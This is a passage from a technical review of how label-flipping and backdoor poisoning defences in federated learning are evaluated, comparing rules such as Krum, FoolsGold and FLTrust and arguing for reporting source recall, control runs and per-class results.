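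| Aggregation rule | 0% malicious | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 6.33 |
| Jebreel and colleagues' defence | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

A coefficient of 6.33 is about what you get when source recall is zero in all but two or three of the 100 rounds, so the model trained with Multi-Krum must have failed almost completely to recognize dogs. At 40%, Multi-Krum was also far less stable than FedAvg, which fits the suspicion that it sometimes favours the attackers. The coefficient should be reported with source recall, though, because a model that recognized just 10% of dogs in every round would have a perfect coefficient of zero.

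The older rules did much better on MNIST. With IID data, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all protected the source digit with up to 40% malicious clients. However, FedAvg also performed well there, so the result is weak evidence that the rules helped. Jebreel and colleagues attribute the contrast with CIFAR-10 largely to model size. This is plausible, but the photographs are also more varied than the digits, and the two tests used different numbers of clients. Training a small and a large model on the same images would isolate the effect of model size.

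### Newer tests that report source recall

Lu tested SRFed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to half of them malicious. The server compares each layer of a client's model with the same layer of the shared model, so that large layers do not outweigh small ones. It then clusters the results and removes the cluster it classifies as malicious. The clients encrypt their models, and the server makes these comparisons without seeing the full models.

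In the hardest MNIST test, the data were strongly non-IID (α = 0.2), and ten of the 20 clients relabelled the digit 0 as 4. SRFed kept source recall, the share of zeros classified correctly, at 70%. Under FedAvg and all five rival defences, including the median and Biscotti (which selects updates with Krum), source recall fell to nearly 0%, although overall accuracy stayed above 80%. Zeros make up only 9.8% of the MNIST test images, so a model can misclassify all of them and still exceed 80% accuracy.

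SRFed's results are much better than those of rival defences, but a model that fails on three in every ten zeros is still badly damaged. On CIFAR-10, where the attackers relabelled airplanes as deer, SRFed kept recall at or above 70% with moderately non-IID data (α = 0.6), while the rivals' recall eventually approached zero. With α = 0.2, SRFed also got worse as the malicious fraction grew.

The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all rely on an honest majority, and with 20 clients Multi-Krum's guarantee covers at most eight malicious ones. Their failure when half the clients are malicious is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence about how they would perform in deployments where an attacker controls a few percent of the clients.

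The tests in *GShield* stop at 25%, which makes them more informative here. They used 50 clients, with half taking part in each round, and moderately non-IID data (α = 0.5). One task was to classify network traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public intrusion-detection dataset. The table gives the F1 score and source recall for the tests in which the first five rounds had no attackers. FLAME is a defence that clusters updates and adds noise to the model.

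| Aggregation rule | F1, 5% malicious | F1, 25% malicious | Source recall, 5% malicious | Source recall, 25% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.974 | 0.975 | 86.3% | 54.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.973 | 0.961 | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| Median | 0.971 | 0.956 | 67.8% | 59.9% |
| FLAME | 0.977 | 0.974 | 85.3% | 54.9% |
| *GShield* | 0.982 | 0.981 | 91.1% | 83.7% |

Under Krum, the model lost 32 points of source recall while its F1 score rose by 0.001. Judged by F1 alone, the stronger attack would have seemed harmless. On CIC-Darknet2020, another network traffic dataset, the damage was visible in the F1 scores too. With 25% malicious clients, source recall under the four older rules fell to about zero, and their F1 scores were only 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the new defence. The attacked class may make up more of that test set, though damage to other classes could also have lowered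 the F1 scores.

This comparison has no FedAvg row, so we cannot tell whether the four older rules helped. Some of its results also look like luck. On CIC-Darknet2020 with five attack-free rounds, all four older rules had much lower source recall with 5% malicious clients than with 10% (14.6% versus 76.0% for the trimmed mean). With non-IID data, the smaller group of malicious clients may have held more of the source class.

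The paper's headline claim appears to rest on that odd result. The 43% to 65% improvement in targeted-class accuracy reported in the abstract matches the advantage over FLAME and the trimmed mean in the test with 5% malicious clients. With 10% malicious clients, the advantage over the best competing defence was 8.4 points.

*GShield*, like Jebreel and colleagues' defence, analyses last-layer gradients. It assumes that the opening rounds are free of attackers and uses them to record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of honest gradients' similarity scores. Afterwards, it accepts a client only if |score − μ| / σ is below a threshold. The experiments kept malicious clients out until the opening rounds were over, but an attacker who took part from the first round could distort μ and σ.

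The three defences make conflicting assumptions about malicious clusters. Jebreel and colleagues treat a denser cluster as more suspicious because attackers share an objective. *GShield* treats the largest and densest cluster as honest, and Lu removes the cluster whose members are less similar to its centre. Each defence measures the similarity of different quantities, so all three could be right in their own tests. But honest clients with nearly identical data can form a dense cluster, and attackers with different data can form a loose one. A test should therefore vary the malicious fraction and the spread of the data, and record which clients the defence removed.

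In each of these three papers, the researchers tested their own defence against rivals whose settings they chose, and the new defence did better in most tests. This makes the size of the new defences' advantage less certain than the low source recall of the older rules, which appears in all three papers.

### Tests that could not have found the loss

In *AntiFLipper*, other researchers test Jebreel and colleagues' defence against a different attack, in which 40% of the clients swap every class with a neighbour (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). The paper reports overall accuracy (averaged over all training rounds), test loss and aggregation time, but not source recall or ASR.

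| Aggregation rule | Overall accuracy, MNIST (IID) | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 (IID) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 96.1% | 63.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 63.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 32.9% |
| Jebreel and colleagues' defence | 97.5% | 70.0% |
| *AntiFLipper* | 97.1% | 70.1% |

The clustering defence did well on both datasets, and this is useful support because the tests were run by researchers with a competing method. Multi-Krum again did well on digits but worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Because this attack damages every class, the results do not show that any of these rules would protect one class from a targeted flip.

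*AntiFLipper*'s own defence relies on accuracy, so a targeted flip is a particularly relevant case. Each client measures how well the current shared model fits its local labels and reports the result. The server lowers the trust of clients with below-average accuracy and raises that of the others. The change in each round is

change in trust = 0.1 × (client's accuracy − average accuracy)²

With 100 clients, each starts with a trust of 0.01. A client is permanently excluded once its trust has been below 0.0005 in six rounds, counting from the third round.

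Suppose the data are IID, 40 of the 100 clients are malicious and the model recognizes 97% of every digit. If the malicious clients swap every class, their reported accuracy is near 0% and the average is about 58%. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.58² = 0.034, which reduces their trust to zero in one round. If they flip only one digit, they report about 87% and the average is about 93%. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.058² = 0.00034, a hundred times smaller.

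At that rate, the malicious clients' trust would take about 30 rounds to fall below the threshold. The defence would catch them within a run of 200 rounds, but only if honest clients reported nearly equal accuracies. An honest client with data hard enough to put it 6 points below the average would receive the same penalty. If the attack succeeded before the server removed the malicious clients, the signal would reverse, because the model would agree with their false labels.

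The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It warns that an attacker could flip only some labels to stay near the threshold, and it makes no guarantee against this. It also assumes that clients cannot falsify their accuracy reports, which requires protected software on every device.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning (2025)* leaves open whether a targeted class is lost, because it treats label flipping as an untargeted attack and reports only overall accuracy for it. By default, 20% of clients are malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracies under label flipping range from 90.1% to 92.5%. If the flip affected only one of the ten classes, that 2.4-point difference could reflect a 24-point difference in the class's recall.

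*A defense method against multi-label poisoning attacks in federated learning* clusters output-layer gradients to find clients that flip several labels at once. For such an attack, a tester needs the source recall and attack success rate for each flipped pair, since an average over the pairs could hide the loss of one class.

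## Defences that lower attack success but damage the model

A model that labels every image as a ship never labels an airplane as a bird, so its ASR for an airplane-to-bird attack is 0%. That is the best possible score, but the model is useless as a classifier. The table shows what models that always predict the same class would score on a test set with ten equally common classes.

| Class the model always predicts | ASR | Source recall | Clean accuracy |
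|---|---|---|---|
| Ship (a third class) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Airplane (the source class) | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Bird (the target class) | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Reporting source recall alongside ASR does not catch every such failure. A model that always predicts "airplane", the source class, scores perfectly on both but misclassifies every image of the other nine classes.

An experiment in *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) produced something close to the ship model. In the defence it tested, the server compares the clients' updates with one that it computes from its own small, correctly labelled dataset. When all 100 examples in that dataset came from a single class, the resulting models for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 misclassified 90% of the test images, while a backdoor attack had an ASR of 0%. Random guessing would also misclassify 90%, but it would give the target label to about a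 tenth of the triggered images. The models therefore probably gave every image the same label, one other than the attacker's target. Under the same attack, FedAvg also misclassified 90% of the images but had an ASR of 100%, as a model that always predicts the target would.

Defences usually fail only partially. The attack success rate (ASR) can be misleadingly low because the model misclassifies source-class examples as a class other than the target, because the defence filters out honest clients that hold a rare class, or because the model fails to learn.

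### How the median can lose a class

In a 2022 test, Jebreel and colleagues gave each of 100 clients images of a single MNIST digit. Ten clients held 7s and ten held 1s, and the malicious clients relabelled their 7s as 1s. Median aggregation usually had an ASR of 0%, but with poor test loss, overall accuracy or source recall.

The likely reason is that the median ignores any change that appears in only a few clients' updates. Suppose ten honest clients have correctly labelled 7s and the other 90 clients have no 7s. One feature inside the network has the value 1 for 7s and 0 for every other digit, and the model currently gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Each of the ten clients' updates would raise the weight from this feature to the output for 7 by 0.9 (the label's value minus the predicted probability) times the learning rate. The other 90 updates don't change that weight, because the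 feature is 0 for all of those clients' images. FedAvg averages the updates and raises the weight by 0.09 times the learning rate. The median of the updates is 0, so the model learns nothing from the feature.

This also stops the attackers, who want to raise the weight from the same feature to the output for 1 but are an even smaller minority. The model therefore doesn't learn to classify these images as either 7s or 1s, and it misclassifies the lost 7s as a third digit.

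Real features overlap between digits, so the median does not block learning completely. The next table gives the coefficient of variation of source recall (standard deviation divided by mean) over the 200 rounds of this test. A dash means the model recognized no 7s in any round. The malicious fractions are apparently fractions of the ten clients with 7s, since only they could flip that digit.

| Aggregation rule | 0% malicious | 10% | 20% | 40% |
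|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Median | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 3.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.27 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 3.43 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.32 | 0.41 | 14.14 | – |
| FoolsGold | 0.38 | – | 1.65 | 0.43 |
| Jebreel and colleagues' defence | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

These coefficients (CV) put an upper limit on recall. Recall lies between 0 and 1, so if its mean is μ, its variance is at most μ · (1 − μ). It follows that

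mean source recall ≤ 1 / (1 + CV²)

With the median defence and no attacker, the model recognized at most 1 / (1 + 2.50²), or about 14%, of the 7s, averaged over training. Its low ASR under attack is therefore poor evidence that it resisted the attack.

### When the defence removes honest clients

Defences that reject unusual updates can also discard honest clients whose data differ from the rest, as Al-Masri points out in *FedTether* (2026). *FLARE* (2025), which proposes a reputation-based defence, warns that valid updates from clients with unique or rare data can look like statistical anomalies.

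Multi-Krum is especially prone to this problem. Fung and colleagues found that it removed honest clients when their updates varied more than the attackers' did. In the one-digit test with 20% malicious clients, its coefficient of variation was 14.14, or √200, which is the value for a model whose recall is above zero in exactly one of 200 rounds. With 40% malicious clients, recall was zero in every round. FedAvg's coefficients in the same settings were 0.44 and 0.77, so the undefended model recognized 7s far more reliably.

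A defence can reduce recall for a class other than the source class. Suppose one honest client holds most of the ship photographs, and a defence against an airplane-to-bird attack removes that client along with the attackers. ASR is at the background rate and airplane recall is normal, but ship recall falls from 90% to 50%. Clean accuracy falls by 4 points if ships make up 10% of the test set, but by only 0.4 points if they make up 1%, which a tester could easily miss. The tester should therefore compare each class's recall with its recall under FedAvg without an attack.

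Some defences exclude clients permanently. *AntiFLipper* does this, and acknowledges that it can ban an honest client whose data stay unusual. If no other client holds the banned client's classes, the model may gradually forget them. It is therefore useful to log the weight each honest client receives and the classes it holds.

### FoolsGold and clients with similar data

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes clients for being too similar instead of too different. They designed it against an attacker who registers many fake clients. Such clients share one goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server assigns weights in five steps:

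1. It measures the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can add up each client's updates over all rounds first, to reduce random variation.
2. It reduces a client's similarity to any other client that has an even closer match elsewhere. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, and it is meant to protect honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker.
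3. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity.
4. It divides all weights by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps a weight of 1.
5. It replaces each weight α by ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At the default setting, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

These steps can favour an attacker who acts alone. Suppose two honest clients have similar data, so their updates have a similarity of 0.9, and the attacker's update has a similarity of 0.3 to each of theirs. Pardoning reduces the attacker's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.1. The weights are then 0.1 for each honest client and 0.9 for the attacker. After the division they are 0.11, 0.11 and 1, and after the last step they are 0, 0 and 1, so the server uses only the poisoned update.

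The one-digit test seems to contain a real case of this. When one of the ten clients with 7s was malicious, FoolsGold's model recognized no 7s in any round. The nine honest clients presumably looked like a group of fake clients, while the single attacker had no close match. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, lists non-IID data as an assumption of FoolsGold, but FoolsGold needs the stronger condition that every honest client differs from all the others. The data in this test were as non-IID as possible but didn't meet that condition, because about ten clients shared each digit.

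In some other settings of this test, FoolsGold did well on source recall and ASR but failed on overall accuracy and test loss. A model that labels too many images as 7s would produce these results, much like the model that always predicts "airplane". Jebreel and colleagues attribute the poor performance to honest clients with the same digit sending very similar updates.

Fung and colleagues had seen a smaller version of the problem in their own network-traffic experiment, in which each of 23 honest clients held data from one class. When a single attacker joined, FoolsGold penalized an honest client for apparently colluding with it, and the model got worse at recognizing that client's class.

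An attack can also succeed because honest clients are similar to each other, as happened in *AntiFLipper*'s tests of the all-class swap. The table compares FoolsGold's overall accuracy with FedAvg's on IID data.

| Aggregation rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| FoolsGold | 0.4% | 70.1% |

Guessing would have given about 10% on MNIST, so an accuracy of 0.4% means the model had learned the swapped labels almost perfectly. FoolsGold must have suppressed the honest majority and kept the attackers. Jebreel and colleagues saw the same reversal with a targeted flip on IID MNIST, where FoolsGold's ASR was close to 100%. They explain that handwritten digits vary little, which makes honest updates very similar. CIFAR-10 photographs vary more, so there the attackers' updates were more similar to each other than the honest ones were.

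These results conflict with the original tests, in which FoolsGold kept the attack rate below 1% on MNIST whether the data were IID or not. One possible reason is that clients in Fung and colleagues' tests computed each update from a random batch of 50 images, while clients in Jebreel and colleagues' tests trained for three passes over all their data. Longer training averages out the random differences between honest clients' updates. Fung and colleagues also report only attack rates when comparing IID and non-IID data, so their results would not show a loss of accuracy.

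Khan and colleagues consider MNIST intrinsically robust to attacks, and found that about 30% of the papers they reviewed test defences only on it. For FoolsGold, however, MNIST was the harder of two datasets, so results on either one would have been a poor guide to results on the other.

### The cost of a defence without an attack

A model can also have a low ASR because it has learned very little. This can happen with Krum, which keeps only one client's update in each round. Cao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Under a backdoor attack, the ASR was 7% with Krum and 96% with either the median or the trimmed mean. But the Krum model misclassified 44% of ordinary test images, compared with 25% for the median and 22% for the trimmed mean.

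An attacked model alone cannot show whether the attack or the defence caused such errors. To separate them, the tester needs four runs: FedAvg and the defence, each with and without the attack. The loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

defence's own cost = accuracy of FedAvg without attack − accuracy of defence without attack

remaining attack damage = accuracy of defence without attack − accuracy of defence under attack

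The two parts add up to the total loss compared with unattacked FedAvg. The next table applies this split to Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for label flipping. Their malicious clients changed every label l to 9 − l, so the attack affected all classes and overall accuracy is a suitable measure. The published error rates are rounded to whole percentages, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

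| Aggregation rule | Error without attack | Error under attack | Defence's own cost | Remaining attack damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16% | 21% | – | 5 points | 5 points |
| Krum | 54% | 56% | 38 points | 2 points | 40 points |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 27% | 8 points | 3 points | 11 points |
| Median | 25% | 45% | 9 points | 20 points | 29 points |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% | 2 points | 0 points | 2 points |

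The Krum model was 35 points less accurate than the attacked model with no defence. Measuring only the attack's damage would hide this, because Krum reduced the accuracy lost to the attack from 5 points to 2. The median and the trimmed mean also left the model less accurate than no defence did.

For a targeted flip, the tester can split the drop in recall for the source class, or for any other class, in the same way. The tester should compare a defence's ASR with the background rate from a run with the same defence and no attack, because the defence may change which classes the model confuses.

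A defence must have the same settings in the runs with and without attackers. Some tests give the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum the true number of attackers. In a run without attackers that number is zero, so the trimmed mean removes nothing and is identical to FedAvg. This is probably why the two have the same coefficient, 0.27, in the first column of the one-digit table. With 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean's coefficient rose to 1.15, while FedAvg's rose only to 0.33. The trimmed mean presumably removed the ten highest values of each parameter, and for a weight that identifies 7s, those may be the values from the ten clients with 7s. The appropriate control is a run without attackers in which the rule still removes 10% from each end. Cao and colleagues seem to have done this, because their trimmed mean lost 8 points without an attack.

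Even a correct control run can miss harm that a defence does only when an attacker is present. FoolsGold's coefficient in the one-digit test was 0.38 without an attacker, not far from FedAvg's. When every honest client has equally close matches, all of them receive the same low weight, and dividing by the largest weight restores their weights to 1. If a single attacker has no close match, the division no longer restores the honest clients' weights to 1. The part of the loss called "remaining attack damage" then includes harm that the defence does in response to the attack. This harm would be visible in a log of honest clients' weights.

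Al-Masri uses the term "robustness tax" for the accuracy lost by using a defence on non-IID data. He tested several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients, using an attack whose small changes stay within the normal spread of updates. Accuracy was 68.1% with FedAvg, 49.2% with the median and 38.7% with Multi-Krum. Because these runs included attackers, the differences may reflect both the accuracy lost to the defences themselves and the attack's effect on those defences.

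FedTether, Al-Masri's own defence, avoids this damage by keeping most updates at full weight. It measures how far each update lies from the median update and reduces a client's weight only if this distance is far outside the usual range. If no client crosses the threshold, the result is exactly FedAvg. FedTether reached 68.5% in the same test. However, a defence that does nothing would also match FedAvg, and FedTether might well leave the barely altered updates of a targeted flip at full weight. Al-Masri tested only attacks on overall accuracy, so the results do not show whether it does.

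### FLTrust: low attack success without a loss of accuracy

FLTrust avoids comparing clients with each other. The server holds a small set of correctly labelled examples, the root dataset, and uses it as a reference in every round:

1. The server trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset, which gives a trusted update g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity cₖ between each client's update gₖ and g₀. The client's trust score is sₖ = max(0, cₖ), so an update that points away from the trusted one gets a score of zero.
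3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀, so that no client can gain influence by sending a larger update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In one formula, where |g| is the length of an update, the combined update is

g = Σₖ sₖ · (|g₀| / |gₖ|) · gₖ / Σₖ sₖ

Suppose the trusted update has a length of 2, an honest update has a length of 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the trusted one, and a malicious update has a length of 20 and a similarity of 0.2. A plain average would give the malicious update five times the honest one's influence. FLTrust shortens both to a length of 2 and weights the honest update 0.75 and the malicious one 0.25, so the malicious update has a third of the honest one's influence.

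In October 2026, Perifanis and Pavlidis ran FLTrust on their sketch classifier, with the same malicious clients that had relabelled circles as donuts under FedAvg. The root dataset contained 100 sketches per class, kept from the earlier central training.

| Malicious fraction | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 97.62% | 97.66% |
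| 30% | 12.60% | 0.80% | 96.48% | 97.64% |
| 100% | 97.80% | 97.80% | 87.92% | 88.02% |

FLTrust met both criteria at 30%. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when there was no attack, and the attack changed the number of correct answers by only one out of 5,000. Perifanis and Pavlidis do not report source recall, but the model misclassified only 118 test images in all. Even if every one of them had been a circle, it would still have recognized 76% of the 500 circles. The true figure is probably much higher, since the model made almost as many errors without an attack.

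With 30% malicious clients, FLTrust gave honest clients an average trust score of 0.41 and malicious ones 0.23. This reduced the malicious clients' share of the total weight from 34% under FedAvg to 19%. FLTrust did not give any client a score of zero in any round, so it did not exclude honest clients with unusual data, although it may have given some of them less weight.

FLTrust did not prevent the attack when every client was malicious. Most of each client's labels were still correct, so the clients' updates agreed with the trusted update in most directions, and their scores averaged 0.23. FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, so lowering them all by the same factor does not change the combined update. The defence delayed the attack by two rounds, with ASR passing 80% in round 9 instead of round 7, so FLTrust would have looked effective in a test that stopped after seven rounds.

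The sketch experiment is a limited test of whether the model keeps learning, because the model already scored 97.66% on these test images before federated training began. A defence that rejected every update would have kept that accuracy, and presumably an ASR near the background rate, so it would have passed too. Federated training mainly improved accuracy on the clients' own, harder sketches, from 90.3% to 91.5% in the run without attackers. Measuring accuracy on such sketches under FLTrust would show whether the defence preserves this gain.

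Cao and colleagues avoided this problem because they trained their models from scratch. On non-IID MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, while FLTrust with all the clients had 5%, so the defence was learning from the clients' data. Together, the two sets of results make a reasonable case for FLTrust, though Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once and their attackers did not adapt to the defence.

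The main obstacle is that the server needs a clean, labelled dataset. Cao and colleagues argue that labelling 100 examples by hand takes little effort, and Perifanis and Pavlidis could reuse data from the central training, but other operators may have no suitable examples.

The root dataset must also resemble the clients' data. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, FLTrust's error rate was 18% when 40% of the root examples came from one class, 21% when 60% did, and 90% when 80% did. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew their root dataset from the same distribution as their test images, which they acknowledge favours the defence. A class missing from the root dataset is a particular risk, because training on the other classes lowers the model's output for that class. Honest clients with examples of the class raise it, so their updates agree less with the trusted update and receive lower trust scores.

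## Reporting the results and reading other people's

The results table can have one row for each of the four runs (FedAvg and the defence, each with and without the attack) and four columns, for clean accuracy, source recall, ASR and target-class recall. The background rates don't need their own column because they are the ASRs in the rows without an attack. Each entry should give the mean and standard deviation over several seeds.

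### The smallest adequate results table

The numbers below are invented. They describe an airplane-to-bird attack on a task with ten equally common classes and 1,000 test images per class. Each entry is a mean over five runs, in percent, followed by the standard deviation. Defences A and B are compared with the same FedAvg runs.

| Run | Clean accuracy | Source recall | ASR | Target recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
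| FedAvg, no attack | 84.0 ± 0.3 | 85 ± 1.5 | 2 ± 0.4 | 80 ± 1.6 |
| FedAvg, attack | 78.3 ± 0.9 | 25 ± 9 | 64 ± 9 | 83 ± 2 |
| Defence A, no attack | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 84 ± 2 | 2 ± 0.5 | 79 ± 2 |
| Defence A, attack | 80.0 ± 0.7 | 66 ± 6 | 20 ± 6 | 81 ± 2 |
| Defence B, no attack | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 60 ± 4 | 2 ± 0.6 | 58 ± 4 |
| Defence B, attack | 62.0 ± 1.6 | 52 ± 5 | 2 ± 0.7 | 56 ± 4 |

Each claim about a defence rests on a comparison between two of these entries.

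| Claim | Entries to compare | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works if nothing stops it | ASR of FedAvg with and without the attack | 64% and 2% |
| The defence prevents the intended mistake | ASR of the defence with and without the attack | A: 20% and 2%; B: 2% and 2% |
| The model still recognizes the source class | Source recall of the defence under attack and of FedAvg without attack | A: 66% and 85%; B: 52% and 85% |
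| The defence costs little when nobody attacks | Clean accuracy of the defence and of FedAvg, both without attack | A: 81.6% and 84.0%; B: 63.0% and 84.0% |
| The model hasn't simply stopped using the target label | Target recall of the defence under attack and of FedAvg without attack | A: 81% and 80%; B: 56% and 80% |

Defence B keeps the ASR at the background rate, so its model makes the mistake the attacker wanted no more often than it would without an attack. However, it recognizes only 52% of airplanes, compared with 66% for A's model. B's source recall is 33 points lower than that of unattacked FedAvg. B loses 25 of those points even without an attacker, and the attack causes the other 8, all through third-class errors.

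The table includes target recall because a model that almost never predicts "bird" has a low ASR for any attack that aims at birds. B's low target recall suggests that this may be lowering its ASR, but its airplane recall is also low, so the model is probably worse overall.

The standard deviations show how much single runs differ. With five runs, the 95% interval for A's ASR is about 12.5% to 27.5%, so a rival with an ASR of 17% would not be clearly better. The table should also give the number of test images, so that readers can tell when a difference is due to only one or two images. Perifanis and Pavlidis report that a single image in their test set changes ASR by 0.2 points but clean accuracy by only 0.02 points.

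Results for a defence that rejects updates should also include the share of honest updates it rejects. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, measures false alarms in rounds without malicious clients. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, reports how much data it removed and how much of that was harmless.

### Why the runs without an attack belong in the table

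Many papers leave out the accuracy columns or the runs without an attack. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Most did not discuss how the defence affects an unattacked model. In the review's own experiments, some defences reached a low ASR against one difficult backdoor on CIFAR-100 only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

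Measuring accuracy only under attack can also misstate how much accuracy a defence removes. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, studied defences that repair a model after training. For each backdoored model they trained a twin with the same settings but at most ten poisoned images, then applied the same defence to both. In the main test on CIFAR-10, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth lowered it by 33. One of the seven, SAU, lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 1.39 points but the twin's by 2.70, so testing only the backdoored model would have shown about half the accuracy that an operator who was never attacked would lose.

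A defence that lowers clean accuracy can even be reported as raising it. For three attacks, *BackdoorBench* used settings that never lowered the learning rate, which left the attacked models under-trained. Defences that retrain the model then finished the training and appeared to improve accuracy. On clean twins for one of these attacks, three such defences raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. They read 48 defence papers in full and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on results of this kind.

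These experiments were not federated, but the same problem can arise if the FedAvg runs stop too early and the defence learns faster. The tester should therefore train FedAvg until its accuracy levels off and give the defence the same number of rounds.

### What a combined score hides

One way to reduce the two main measures to a single number is to average them:

combined score = (clean accuracy + 1 − ASR) / 2

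Both invented defences score 80%, which is (80% + 80%) / 2 for A and (62% + 98%) / 2 for B.

A single score is useful for ranking thirty defences, and a program that searches for the best rejection threshold needs one number to maximize. But any such score contains a judgement about which errors matter more, and in the equal average that judgement is implicit.

To find the hidden weighting, take 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. A makes 200 errors, and 20 of them are airplanes labelled as birds. B makes 380 errors, and 2 of them are airplanes labelled as birds. If one airplane labelled as a bird does as much harm as k other errors, the total harm is

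A: 180 + 20k

B: 378 + 2k

The totals are equal when k = 11, so the equal average gives the attacker's mistake 11 times the weight of any other. In general, the weight is 1 + 1/π(s), where π(s) is the source class's share of the test set. The weight would be 3 with two equally common classes and 101 with a hundred, although the number of classes is unrelated to how harmful the mistake is.

An operator who considers all errors equally bad should choose A, which makes 200 errors to B's 380. With k = 50, the weighted totals are 1,180 for A and 478 for B, so B is better. A paper that uses a combined score should state and justify its weighting, and still print the separate columns so readers can apply their own.

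The equal average can also give a useless model a higher score than one that mostly works. With ten equal classes, a model that labels everything as a ship scores (10% + 100%) / 2 = 55%. The sketch classifier of Perifanis and Pavlidis scores only 45% when every client is malicious, although it still recognizes nearly everything except circles.

*BackdoorBench* uses a different score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which compares the defended model with the attacked model that had no defence:

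DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1) / 2

If accuracy rises, the second term is zero, so the defence gets no credit for the gain. In the invented example, A lowers ASR by 44 points and raises accuracy by 1.7, so its DER is (0.44 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.720. B lowers ASR by 62 points and accuracy by 16.3, so its DER is (0.62 − 0.163 + 1) / 2 = 0.729. B scores higher only because the formula ignores A's accuracy gain; without the cut-off at zero, both would score 0.729. Xu and colleagues found that the cut-off hid an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 published results for the under-trained models and in none of 25 for properly trained ones.

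*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) proposes a backdoor defence and reports accuracy, ASR and DER side by side, so readers can at least check the DER against the other two figures.

For tuning, a limit on accuracy loss is often easier to justify than a weighting. *Pick your Poison* (2023) defines a defence's effectiveness as the lowest ASR it can reach without losing more than a set amount of accuracy. In one example, the defence stops if a model that started at 95% accuracy falls below 93%. If the limit in the invented example were 5 points below unattacked FedAvg, A would pass with 80.0% and B would fail. Defences against targeted flips should also have a limit on source recall, since an accuracy limit does little to protect a single class.

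The choice also depends on how likely an attack is. Xu and colleagues calculate a defence's expected cost by weighting its cost with and without an attack by the probability p of each case. The same calculation can show when A is worth using instead of FedAvg:

| Measure | FedAvg | Defence A | A is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected clean accuracy | 84.0 − 5.7p | 81.6 − 1.6p | 59% |
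| Expected source recall | 85 − 60p | 84 − 18p | 2.4% |

Defence A is worthwhile in terms of accuracy only if an attack is more likely than not, but it is worthwhile in terms of airplane recall even if the chance of an attack is one in forty. An operator who looked only at accuracy might therefore reject a defence that protects the class they care about.

### Results for each class and each client

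Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed evaluated the model separately for each client. Nearly all the others reported only the shared model's overall performance. The 4% counts papers that broke results down by client, not by class, so we can't use it to work out how many reported source recall.

Per-client accuracy can reveal a targeted flip if the data are non-IID. In the invented example, the attack on FedAvg lowers airplane recall by 60 points. A client whose images are 60% airplanes loses about 36 points of accuracy, a client with 10% airplanes loses 6, and a client with none loses nothing. If all clients have the same mix of classes, they all lose about 6 points, so per-client accuracy contains no more information than overall accuracy. Per-class recall shows the damage in both cases.

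Khan and colleagues also tested how an unequal mix of classes affects accuracy. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients and the trimmed mean as the defence, first on the usual balanced data and then with 90% of the training images removed from every class except class 0. This left 5,000 images of class 0 and 500 of each other class. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

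| Setting | Overall accuracy | Mean per-class accuracy | Class 0 | Average of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no attack | 70.8% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| Balanced, attack | 42.7% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 45.5% |
| Imbalanced, no attack | 68% | 52% | 86.2% | 48% |
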